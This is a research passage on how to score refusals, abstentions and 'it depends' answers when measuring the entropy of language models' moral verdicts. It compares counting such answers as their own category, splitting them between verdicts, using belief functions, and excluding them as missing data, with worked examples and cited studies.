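Coders have much less to decide when a model can select abstention as one of its options. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. The researchers gave nine models, all since superseded, 14 pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They repeated the series 60 times with each model. The pairs came from an earlier experiment with people, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with human ones.

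When the only options were the two patients, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% of the models' choices. But the human figure reflects disagreement between people, each of whom may have been certain, while a model's figure reflects how much one system's choices vary.

The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin", which lets a single respondent express hesitation. People chose it at a fairly steady rate across the pairs. The models chose it significantly less often, and rarely overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still far less often than people did. Four smaller open models, which the researchers tested on a larger set of pairs, never chose it.

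A coin toss might be an unappealing way to express doubt, so the researchers also tried "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose any of them, but the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained. The share of non-verdict answers therefore depends partly on how a study phrases the option.

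Dickerson and colleagues argue that indecision can be a meaningful result, because it may signal an unresolved conflict between values or a need for more thought. Their comparison supports this well. Discarding the coin tosses would have hidden one of the clearest differences between people and models. Splitting each toss between the two patients would have made a hesitant person look the same as someone whose choices were inconsistent.

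Their other tests give reasons not to read too much into each abstention. At a sampling temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish. The researchers also trained the four open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. The models then abstained much more often, but more than 60% of their abstentions were on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some of these misses were unavoidable because people differ in what makes them hesitate, and the training data didn't identify who had made each decision.

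### When every answer is a non-verdict

The main objection to the own-category rule is that a model that always abstains has zero entropy, just like a model that always gives the same verdict. In the kidney study, for example, the models normally saw their earlier answers as they worked through the pairs. When the researchers removed that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. Under the own-category rule, its entropy on those pairs is zero, as it would be if it had always chosen the lighter drinker.

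The problem appears even when a model abstains much less than 100% of the time. The table gives the entropy for different shares of non-verdict answers, first for a model whose verdicts are evenly split and then for one whose verdicts are all the same.

| Non-verdict share | Verdicts evenly split | Verdicts all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 1.369 bits | 0.469 bits |
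| 50% | 1.500 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 90% | 0.569 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A model that begins to give fewer verdicts can therefore score higher or lower on this scale, depending on where it starts. If all its verdicts agree, one non-verdict answer in ten gives the same entropy as nine in ten. When nine answers in ten contain no verdict, a model whose verdicts conflict scores only 0.1 bits higher than one whose verdicts all agree.

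Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, describe a similar problem with factual questions. They study per-token entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-word probabilities are as it writes a single answer. High values helped identify made-up answers from four small open models. But they point out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so the measure can't distinguish the refusal from a confident correct answer. They conclude that the signal becomes less useful as models learn to decline questions they can't answer.

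Semantic entropy compares several complete answers, so that finding doesn't automatically apply to it. But the calculation leads to the same conclusion. If a model has learned to refuse a question and does so in all ten samples, the refusals form one cluster and the entropy is zero.

Developers can use semantic entropy to produce this effect. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues wanted to stop a model from guessing at factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each training question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and computed the semantic entropy. If it exceeded a chosen threshold, they replaced the model's answer in the training data with "I don't know the answer"; otherwise they kept the model's usual answer. They then trained the model on these examples. The method doesn't require a set of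 correct answers, so a developer could apply it to moral questions too.

If the training worked perfectly, a question that used to get ten different answers, with an entropy of 3.322 bits, would get "I don't know the answer" every time and have an entropy of zero. A question below the threshold would get the model's usual answer every time, so its entropy would also be zero. The scores would no longer show which questions the model was uncertain about before the training. In practice some differences would probably remain, since Tjandra and colleagues report that their models didn't fully learn the training examples. They tested the trained models with one answer per question, so they didn't measure how far the entropy fell.

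A defender of the own-category rule can reply that zero is still correct because the trained model's answers don't vary. This reply works if entropy is supposed to measure consistency, but not if it is supposed to measure moral uncertainty, because the training may have changed only what the model says without making it any better at deciding between the verdicts.

### Reporting the non-verdict rate as well

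One remedy is to report the share of non-verdict answers alongside the entropy. A model that always abstains and a model that always answers "wrong" both have an entropy of zero, but their non-verdict rates are 100% and 0%, respectively.

Tjandra and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. A model that answers all 2,500 questions in a test and gets 70% right would have the same accuracy as one that answers only ten and gets 70% of those right. The researchers therefore combine the numbers of right and wrong answers into a single distance from an ideal model that answers everything correctly. The first model scores 0.30 and the second 0.71, with lower scores being better. Moral questions can't be scored this way, because "it depends" may be the best answer to some of them and nobody can say what the ideal rate of abstention is, so the two numbers have to stay separate.

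For a single question, they are enough to undo the mixing. Rearranging the formula for the own-category rule gives the entropy of the verdicts alone:

$$H_V = \frac{H_{\text{own}} - h(q)}{1-q}$$

In the running example, $H_V = (1.361 - 0.971)/0.6 = 0.650$ bits. The calculation fails when $q$ is 1, because there are no verdicts to measure. It is also uninformative when nine of ten sampled answers contain no verdict, because $H_V$ is always zero when there is no other verdict to compare the remaining one with.

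Averages over many questions are less informative, and averages are what most studies publish. Consider two invented models answering four questions:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half "wrong", half "not wrong" | Half "wrong", half non-verdict |
| 2 | Half "wrong", half "not wrong" | Half "wrong", half non-verdict |
| 3 | All non-verdict | All non-verdict |
| 4 | All non-verdict | All "wrong" |

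Both models have an average entropy of 0.5 bits and a non-verdict rate of 50%, but Model A gives contradictory verdicts on every question it judges, while Model B never does. To tell them apart, a study has to publish both numbers for each question, or add the entropy of the verdicts as a third number. The combined entropy then adds little, since a reader can work it out from the other figures.

Another remedy is to separate refusals from "it depends" answers and give each its own category. If the four non-verdict answers about the dying friend were two refusals and two "it depends" answers, the entropy would rise from 1.361 to 1.761 bits. The split doesn't change the entropy of a model that always abstains in the same way. Ten refusals have an entropy of zero, and so do ten "it depends" answers, because the formula uses only the size of each category. But if the shares are published under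 the category names, a reader can see that one model always declines to judge while another always asks whether the friend wanted to know.

Separating the categories also makes the coding harder. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that two people using their five labels agreed on only about two thirds of the free-form replies, and the boundary between No One At Fault and No Verdict was one source of difficulty. Their No Verdict label covers both requests for more information and replies that give only advice, so a finer scheme would add another boundary for coders to disagree about. Even accurate labels would not show whether an answer reflects the model's own confidence, because developers can train a model to say "it depends" as easily as "I don't know".

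## The case for counting them as uncertainty between the verdicts

If a model summarizes both sides in all ten of its answers, the own-category rule gives an entropy of zero, which misleads a researcher who wants to know how undecided the model is between "wrong" and "not wrong". The splitting rule serves that researcher better. If it divides each summary equally, the ten summaries count as five votes for each verdict, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two verdicts.

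In the ten answers about the dying friend, equal shares of the four non-verdict answers add 0.2 to each verdict, which makes 0.7 for "wrong" and 0.3 for "not wrong":

$$H = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3) = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 \text{ bits}$$

The six verdicts alone have an entropy of 0.650 bits, so the four non-verdict answers raise the score. Dividing non-verdict answers equally between the verdicts always moves the result towards an even split, so a higher rate of them can never make a model look more decided, whereas it can under the own-category rule.

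Splitting these answers equally between the verdicts also corrects the misleading comparison that grouping produced earlier. Entropy falls from 1.771 to 0.722 bits for the model that answered "wrong" six times and gave four different "it depends" answers, while it stays at 1 bit for the model that contradicted itself half the time.

### When one answer describes the whole spread

A single answer could, in principle, describe the whole range of answers that sampling is meant to reveal. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that, when asked for France's main city, replies that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille are possible. Similarly, a model that gives the arguments for and against a lie about equal weight could express an even split in one both-sides summary. Counting that summary as half a vote for each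 verdict would record that split.

This argument works only if such descriptions are accurate, and on factual questions they often aren't. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, to reason about the possible answers to a question and then summarise them. On 36% of the questions, the summary offered several possibilities even though the model's sampled answers all agreed. Models trained to reason at length did no better. The summaries became more faithful when the model first received ten or twenty of its own sampled answers, but this requires the researcher to sample those answers first.

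Models seem to express their uncertainty better when they have to give numbers. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to price a one-dollar bet on each possible answer, with the prices adding up to a dollar. The entropy of these prices distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than semantic entropy did. So a model's statement about its uncertainty can contain information that sampling doesn't capture, though an ordinary both-sides summary doesn't include such prices.

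A summary may also repeat a familiar debate instead of reporting the model's own uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, want models to explain in words which possibilities remain open and why. They warn that such an explanation has to reflect the model's own state, not a list of possibilities common in its training data. This is a serious worry for moral questions because so much writing presents them as two-sided debates. A researcher can compare the summaries with the verdicts in the same sample, but small samples make this a weak check. The six verdicts about the dying friend split five to one, and a model equally likely to give either verdict would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

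### Three ways of dividing an answer

The default is to split each of these answers equally between the verdicts, but a researcher can also go by any preference the answer expresses, or ask the model a follow-up question that requires a choice. The table applies each method to the same ten answers, using invented preferences and follow-up replies.

| Version | What happens to the four non-verdict answers | "Wrong" / "not wrong" | Entropy | Main assumption |
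|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each counts half towards each verdict | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.881 bits | No verdict means no lean |
| Stated lean | Each counts three quarters towards "wrong" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.722 bits | The wording translates into a number |
| Follow-up question | One becomes "wrong", three become "not wrong" | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.971 bits | The choice reveals a lean that was already there |

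Dividing a refusal equally among the verdicts needs no further judgment from the coder, but the result depends on how the researcher lists the verdicts. Suppose a study divides "not wrong" into "permissible" and "obligatory". A refusal then counts one third towards each of three verdicts, so two thirds of it counts towards "not wrong". If the researcher later merges the two categories, the ten answers have shares of 0.633 and 0.367 and an entropy of 0.948 bits, although the model's answers have not changed.

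Weighting the verdicts by an answer's stated lean, instead of equally, uses more of what the model wrote. "Most people would call this wrong, though some would put kindness first" endorses neither view, but it seems to lean towards "wrong". It is hard to choose a number for that lean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability associated with each of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence on a set of science questions. "Pretty sure" is at 1.000, "I think" at 0.710 and "almost certain" at only 0.677, an order that few English speakers would expect. Having another model assign the numbers introduces a different error, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models give probability words higher values than people do.

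A follow-up question avoids this translation, but it may create the lean it is supposed to reveal. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which examined a popular political questionnaire, concluded that prompts forcing a choice substantively change how models respond and do not reveal hidden values. *GYROval* (2026) reviews other, conflicting findings. In one study it cites, forced choices were close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open formats.

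A model that readily chooses isn't necessarily giving a more trustworthy answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how the format of a moral question shifts the reply, and the largest biases occurred where models refused less than 1% of the time. It therefore makes sense to ask the follow-up question in several forms and count a lean only if it stays the same across them. Some models will still not choose. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), many models gave a valid decision within one or two attempts, but others kept refusing for much longer, and small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how many eventually answered.

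### Weighing a hedged verdict

A hedged verdict takes a side, so the simplest policy is to count it as a full vote for that side. But a researcher who splits an "it depends" evenly between the verdicts may reasonably want to split "probably wrong" too, with the larger share going to "wrong". Suppose all five "wrong" answers in the sample were "probably wrong", and each counted as 0.8 of a vote for "wrong" and 0.2 for "not wrong". With the four non-verdict answers still split evenly, the totals would be six votes for "wrong" and four for "not wrong", and the entropy would rise from 0.881 to 0.971 bits.

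The weight given to a hedge should depend on what it qualifies. "Probably wrong" expresses limited confidence about the particular lie being judged. "Usually wrong, though not always" may be a confident statement about lies in general, which would make it closer to an "it depends" answer that leans towards "wrong".

Weighting can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in "wrong" and expresses this both in its wording and in how often it gives each verdict, answering "probably wrong" eight times in ten and "probably not wrong" twice. Counted as full votes, these answers give shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.722 bits. If each answer instead counts as 0.8 of a vote for its verdict and 0.2 for the other, the shares become 0.68 and 0.32 and the entropy rises to 0.904 bits, although the model is no less confident. Weighting adds information if the hedges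 express doubt that sampling doesn't show, but full votes are better if they express the same doubt. A researcher can't tell which is true from the ten answers, so it is safer to report the entropy both ways.

### Support for both verdicts at once

The set-valued version counts an "it depends" answer as support for the set of both verdicts, instead of dividing it between the individual verdicts.

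Pollsters have tried this with undecided voters. Before Germany's 2021 federal election, the polling company Civey let undecided respondents name all the parties they were still considering, and Kreiss and Augustin (2021) analysed the results in *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*. One week before the vote, 533 of 4,730 respondents were undecided. Conventional polls make such people pick one party or leave them out. Kreiss and Augustin object that leaving them out assumes they resemble decided voters, when the two groups appeared to differ in their data. For example, people over 65 were much less likely to be undecided between the Social Democrats and the Greens than to support one of them.

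Kreiss and Augustin distinguish two ways to interpret the set of parties an undecided voter is considering. On the epistemic reading, the voter will eventually choose one of them, and we don't yet know which. On the ontic reading, being torn between those parties is itself the voter's position. The splitting rule applies the epistemic reading to non-verdict answers, and the own-category rule applies the ontic reading. The epistemic reading is easier to defend for voters, because they have to choose on election day, while a model may never have to reach a verdict. Even for voters, Kreiss and Augustin stress that an assumption about how the undecided will divide can't be tested with the poll's own data.

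The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, provides the mathematics. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of verdicts, where ordinary probability distributes it over single verdicts. For the ten answers the masses are

$$m(\{\text{wrong}\}) = 0.5, \quad m(\{\text{not wrong}\}) = 0.1, \quad m(\{\text{wrong}, \text{not wrong}\}) = 0.4$$

The mass that supports "wrong" alone is a lower bound on its probability, and adding the mass of the shared set gives the upper bound. The probability of "wrong" is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of "not wrong" is between 0.1 and 0.5. The set of probability distributions that satisfy these bounds is called a credal set.

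To get a single probability for each verdict, a researcher has to divide the shared mass. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, use the pignistic probability, which divides the mass of each set $A$ equally among its $|A|$ members:

$$\text{BetP}(v) = \sum_{A \ni v} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

For "wrong" this is $0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7$, the same as under equal shares. But 0.7 is only the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 0.9, and the masses don't justify choosing it over any other point in that range.

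Mubashar and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Joe likes to play" to show what the single number leaves out. A model might give "baseball" and "basketball" a probability of one half each because Joe likes both equally, or because it has no idea which he likes. The pignistic probabilities are the same, but in the first case each word has a mass of 0.5, and in the second the pair has a mass of 1. The masses also distinguish an even split of verdicts from ten "it depends" answers, which get the same score when each "it depends" is divided equally between the verdicts.

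### Belief functions and credal sets in language models

Mubashar and colleagues trained three small open models to assign belief to sets of possible next tokens. These sets contain words and parts of words, not complete answers.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, add several adapters (small sets of extra trained weights) to one base model and record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each meaning. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds every rival's highest. Otherwise, it returns all the answers still in contention. On factual questions, this improved accuracy by up to 19 percentage points over semantic entropy when both methods answered the same share of questions.

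The same rule returns both verdicts for the ten answers about the dying friend, because the lower bound for "wrong" and the upper bound for "not wrong" are both 0.5. If one of the non-verdict answers had been "wrong", the bounds would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule would have returned only "wrong". When there are two possible verdicts, the rule returns a single one only if more than half of all the answers, including the non-verdict ones, support it, so there is no need to estimate how the "it depends" answers would divide.

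Yang and colleagues get their bounds by prompting the model for the lowest plausible and the highest defensible probability of each answer. A narrow range around 50% can then express indifference, and a wide one ignorance. They tested this on puzzles in which GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule for changing strings of letters. Random changes to the examples raised the model's single-number uncertainty but hardly affected the width of its ranges. Giving the model more examples narrowed the ranges as its errors fell. This is good evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in a puzzle with a known solution, but nobody can run the same check on a disputed moral question.

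For two verdicts, Yang and colleagues' measure of imprecision is the upper bound minus the lower bound. In the ten-answer sample it is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, the share of non-verdict answers. The set-valued version therefore amounts to reporting that share as a separate number. The bounds in these three systems come from training, disagreement between adapters or direct questions, so none of the results shows that a model's "it depends" answers are a good source of bounds.

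### Undecided is not the same as 50% confident

Equal shares treat "I can't say" as a probability of one half. The view that suspending judgment is an attitude of its own, which supported the own-category rule, also counts against equal shares. The problem is clearest when the questions are related. In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder discuss an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue marbles. A person can reasonably suspend judgment on whether all the marbles drawn will be blue, and also on whether some will.

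Suppose a researcher describes ten different lies and asks a model whether all ten were wrong and whether at least one was. The model replies "I can't say" to both questions. Splitting each reply equally between yes and no gives both claims a probability of 0.5. But if all ten lies were wrong, then at least one was, so the two probabilities can be equal only if there is no chance that some lies were wrong and others acceptable. The equal split therefore implies that the model is certain either every lie was wrong or none was, which is an implausible reading of "I can't say".

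Rejecting the philosophical argument doesn't justify equal shares. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends, against Jane Friedman's objections, the view that suspending judgment means having any precise credence between 0 and 1. On that view, someone who is 90% confident that a lie is wrong still suspends judgment, so "I'm undecided" is as compatible with a 90/10 split as with an even one.

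Assigning each claim an interval from 0 to 1 avoids the false certainty. Brössel and Eder report an objection to this too: a person would rather bet that some marbles are blue than that all of them are, and identical intervals can't represent that preference. They instead propose treating confidence as a weighted average of the results of several ways of reasoning. On this view, whether someone suspends judgment depends partly on a higher-order attitude towards that confidence.

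A defender of the splitting rule can reply that equal shares are a convention for scoring one question at a time, chosen so that a model that never takes a side gets the highest score. I see no contradiction in that, but under this convention the 0.7 in the example is not the model's probability that the lie is wrong, and combining such numbers across questions can give meaningless results.

### Sure that both acts are permissible

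A model may decline to choose between two options because it is confident of a different answer. Suppose it replies that lying to the friend and telling the truth are both permissible. If the question was whether the lie is wrong, this reply means "not wrong", and splitting it between the two verdicts would assign half its weight to one the model has rejected. Coding the reply as "not wrong" avoids this error.

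Recoding doesn't help when a study asks which of two acts the model would choose. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. Splitting each of these answers equally between the two sides would give 1 bit of indecision between selfishness and generosity, but a firm preference for compromise explains the answers at least as well. The researchers removed the balanced option from the main experiment, which forced the models to take sides but also prevented them from expressing that preference.

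"Reasonable people disagree about this" is harder to classify, because a model that is certain people disagree may or may not have a view of its own. Survey responses can be ambiguous in the same way. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research in which respondents used a middle category both for moderate agreement and for being undecided. The best defense of the splitting rule is that it measures indecision about the question asked, which certainty about other people's opinions doesn't settle. This defense is fair if the model has no view of its own, but the rule wrongly counts a model that withholds its view as undecided.

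### Maximal or minimal uncertainty?

Calling a model's uncertainty epistemic is a problem even when the model really is split between two verdicts. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci describe a learner estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. After training, it has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1. The outcome is therefore certain to be "yes" or certain to be "no", but the learner can't tell which.

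When two equally plausible candidates remain and each predicts a different outcome with certainty, researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining candidates say it is at its maximum. The total entropy is 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information because each candidate has zero entropy by itself. Researchers who instead count the remaining candidates say the uncertainty is close to its minimum, because only two are left out of infinitely many. For them, uncertainty is highest when a learner finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. That learner also has a total entropy of 1 bit, but its mutual information is only 0.279 bits. A third group looks at how much training data resembled the question, so its answer depends on that data.

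A both-sides summary that presents two firm and incompatible positions resembles the learner with two candidates left. Splitting it equally between them gives 1 bit, which matches the first group's figure. But the splitting rule is only meant to measure total entropy, which is 1 bit for both learners, so the dispute over labels doesn't change the score. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci accept that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are still useful terms if researchers define them and state their intended use.

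Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical answer in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They call uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment. If a model always answers "it depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth", splitting that answer equally between "wrong" and "not wrong" gives an entropy of 1 bit. The researcher can then supply the missing fact, telling the model in half the trials that the friend has asked and in the other half that the friend hasn't. If the model then always answers "wrong" when the friend has asked and "not wrong" when the friend hasn't, the clarification has removed the whole bit. If it still summarizes both sides in either case, the bit remains, and the condition the model named was not what kept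 it from a verdict.

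## The case for treating them as missing data

The exclusion rule drops non-verdict answers, which the splitting rule would count partly toward each side of the question. Under the exclusion rule, the ten answers about the dying friend have an entropy of 0.650 bits, calculated from the six verdicts alone. The full sample would have the same entropy if the other four answers had also been verdicts, split in the same five-to-one ratio. Most of the dispute about the exclusion rule is over whether it is reasonable to assume this.

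### Refusals that come from a content policy

Developers train models to decline certain subjects, and some services add filters that block them. Such a refusal depends on the question's subject, and the model might have refused whichever verdict it would otherwise have given. If so, the refusal carries no information about whether the model leans towards "wrong" or "not wrong". The splitting rule would still count it as doubt, and the own-category rule would mix the policy's effects with the model's moral judgments.

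Suppose a model answers "wrong" five times as often as "not wrong", and an update makes it refuse 40% of the time without changing that ratio. Under the exclusion rule, its entropy is 0.650 bits before and after the update. Under the splitting rule it rises to 0.881 bits, and under the own-category rule to 1.361. Someone who wants to know whether the update changed the model's moral views should prefer the exclusion rule, because the added refusals don't affect its result.

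*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* contains a likely example of such a policy. Two of its twenty dilemmas, both veterinary, triggered refusals from only some providers' models, so the main comparison used the other 18. Differences between companies' content rules explain this pattern more easily than moral doubt about the two cases.

The argument is much weaker for other non-verdict answers. "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth" responds to the question, so dropping it discards the model's answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* separated the two kinds. In one experiment, models stated a decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which option they chose or that they made "no clear commitment". Policy refusals went on a separate list. When models from two families did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Agreement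 would probably be lower for replies to open questions, which don't ask for a decision, but a researcher can at least try to exclude policy refusals and keep the undecided answers.

### MoralChoice and its default of one half

The best-known example of exclusion in this field is MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues gave to 28 models in six question forms. They sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. A program then assigned each answer to one of the scenario's two actions, trying exact matches first, then common variants, then word stems. Scherrer and colleagues call the entropy of the two actions' shares "action entropy" and say it corresponds to semantic entropy. That is true as long as every answer chooses an action, since the program has no category for refusals.

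Some models replied that they couldn't make an ethical decision for the user. Scherrer and colleagues therefore began each prompt with rules that limited the model to the permitted answers and forbade any reply starting with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". They excluded the invalid answers that still came back. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under a particular form of the question, they set the likelihood of each action to 0.5.

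Under this default, one more refusal can move a form from the lowest possible entropy to the highest. One valid answer and nine refusals give 0 bits, because only one verdict is counted, while ten refusals give 1 bit. In effect, the survey applies the exclusion rule as long as there is at least one valid answer, and the splitting rule when there are none.

The six forms also have equal weight, however few valid answers each contains. Suppose a model chooses the first action in all ten answers to five of the forms, and refuses nine times out of ten in the sixth. The total entropy then depends on one answer:

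| The tenth answer in the sixth form | Share of the second action over all forms | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 0 bits |
| Refusal | 0.083 | 0.414 bits |
| Second action | 0.167 | 0.650 bits |

In the middle row, the model never chooses the second action at all.

Scherrer and colleagues report that invalid answers were about 1% or less for most models, so the default probably had little effect on their averages. Later studies have kept the general approach. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reuses the MoralChoice scenarios, tells models to choose A or B and cuts the reply off after three tokens, partly to get fewer invalid answers. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asks six models to rate moral vignettes in several languages and excludes refusals, which made up 1.29% of the 51,840 planned observations.

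### More refusals where the question is hard

A low average refusal rate can hide a difference between easy and hard questions. In MoralChoice's clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, only Google's text-bison-001 tended to refuse, returning an empty reply to about 1% of queries. In the ambiguous scenarios, text-bison-001, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and three small models had relatively high refusal rates, even with the rules against refusing.

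The three small models are weak evidence of a real difference. They usually replied with a bare "I cannot", a phrase that also appears in the instructions. The researchers noticed small models repeating that phrase before random text in the clear scenarios, and did not count those replies as refusals. The two larger models are better evidence, because most of their refusals referred to the scenario.

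Those two were also among the seven models that Scherrer and colleagues found had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios. The seven had an average entropy of 0.7 bits, which is roughly an 80/20 split between the actions. But those two refused relatively often, so their preferences describe only the cases they were willing to judge. Their refusals may reflect doubt, or they may reflect a content policy, since the ambiguous scenarios include killing and assisted suicide.

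### Two tokens with 98% of the probability

Kwon and colleagues apply the exclusion rule to single tokens in their study of self-driving cars. They take the probabilities that a model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the two so that they add up to 1:

$$p_1 = \frac{P(\text{"1"})}{P(\text{"1"}) + P(\text{"2"})}$$

If "1" had a probability of 0.5, "2" had 0.1 and everything else had 0.4, $p_1$ would be 0.833 and the entropy would be 0.650 bits, as in the ten-answer sample.

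Across the 32 models, "1" and "2" together held 0.984 of the probability on average, so the rescaling changed little. If a model gives "1" all of that 0.984, its entropy after rescaling is zero. Even if the missing 0.016 had gone entirely to "2", the entropy would have been only 0.118 bits.

The figure of 0.984 shows that the format worked, but the small remainder doesn't show that these models would rarely abstain if asked openly. The researchers told them to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" and to respond with one word only. They also started each reply with "Case", after which a number is almost the only sensible continuation. A model that would otherwise have written "Neither outcome is acceptable" couldn't start its reply that way.

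Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten small open models 2,998 questions from opinion polls and computed entropy both over the answer letters alone and over the whole vocabulary. For every model, both measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with how divided the human respondents were. This is mildly encouraging for exclusion, since the correlation remained when the other tokens were dropped. However, their prompt also asked for the label of an answer, so the results can't show what exclusion would lose in a free conversation.

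The answer format can greatly affect how often models give non-verdict answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values they would put first, such as truthfulness or privacy. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they chose one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, however, models seldom took the option to abstain. The difference may come from the task, the models or the wording of the extra options. A study that offers only two answers can't show how often its models would choose a non-verdict option if they had one.

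### What exclusion gains and loses

Mahajan and colleagues also provide the best evidence for excluding such answers. They compared the values that models say they prefer with the values they favor when choosing between actions in concrete dilemmas. When both tasks allowed only two answers, the two rankings of values correlated at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers let the model decline to rank a pair of values and dropped the pairs it declined, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

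The benefit disappeared when models could also abstain in the dilemmas. Many models then abstained so often that few choices were left to rank, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues had excluded neutral answers, following a convention of survey research, but they conclude that studies should model neutrality explicitly. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when the exclusion rule leaves few verdicts.

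### Filling the gaps with the most common answer

Another approach is to replace each missing answer with a likely one. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, twenty models choose between two defensible courses of action, 30 or 50 times per scenario. The main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable replies, while an alternative version replaces each with the most common answer for that scenario. Combining the choice to exclude or replace with others, such as whether to keep a duplicated scenario, gives 48 versions of the analysis. The conclusions about how stably the benchmark ranks the models hold in all of them.

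That result doesn't apply to entropy. The benchmark measures agreement between rankings with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, and filling the gaps changed it by at most 0.0051. A model can keep its place in a ranking while the spread of its answers changes. Filling gaps with the most common answer always adds to the largest group, which makes the sample look more unanimous. In the ten answers about the dying friend, all four gaps would become "wrong". The split would be nine to one, and the entropy would fall from 0.650 to 0.469 bits, the lowest value that any way of filling the four gaps could produce.

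The benchmark also shows that missing answers can be unevenly distributed. In English, 2,658 of 148,500 replies (1.79%) were unusable. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and the rest were mostly blank or unreadable. Four models gave no usable reply to some scenarios, which left 38 combinations of model and scenario without an answer. With 30 attempts each, these combinations account for 1,140 unusable replies, or 43% of the total, although they make up less than 1% of all combinations. Filling in missing replies with the most common answer can't help in these cases, because there are no usable replies to take it from.

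### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what causes a value to be missing. The names are easy to confuse, since "missing at random" allows a systematic cause as long as the researcher has recorded it.

| Kind | What refusing depends on | Example | Effect of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to the question or the verdict | A server fault replaces some answers with an error message | A smaller sample, but no bias |
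| Missing at random | Something the researcher has recorded | A model refuses more often when the question contains the word "kill", whichever verdict it would have given | No bias if the researcher analyses each wording separately |
| Missing not at random | The missing verdict itself | A model refuses when it would otherwise have said "not wrong" | The remaining verdicts misrepresent the model |

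In the case described in the last row, excluding refusals can badly distort the entropy estimate. Suppose that without any safety training a model would have answered "wrong" five times and "not wrong" five times, and that training turned four of the "not wrong" answers into refusals. This gives the same sample as before, with five "wrong" answers, one "not wrong" and four refusals. Excluding the refusals gives 0.650 bits, while the entropy of the original verdicts was 1 bit. If all four refusals had replaced "wrong" answers instead, the original entropy would have been 0.469 bits, so exclusion can overestimate the entropy as well as underestimate it.

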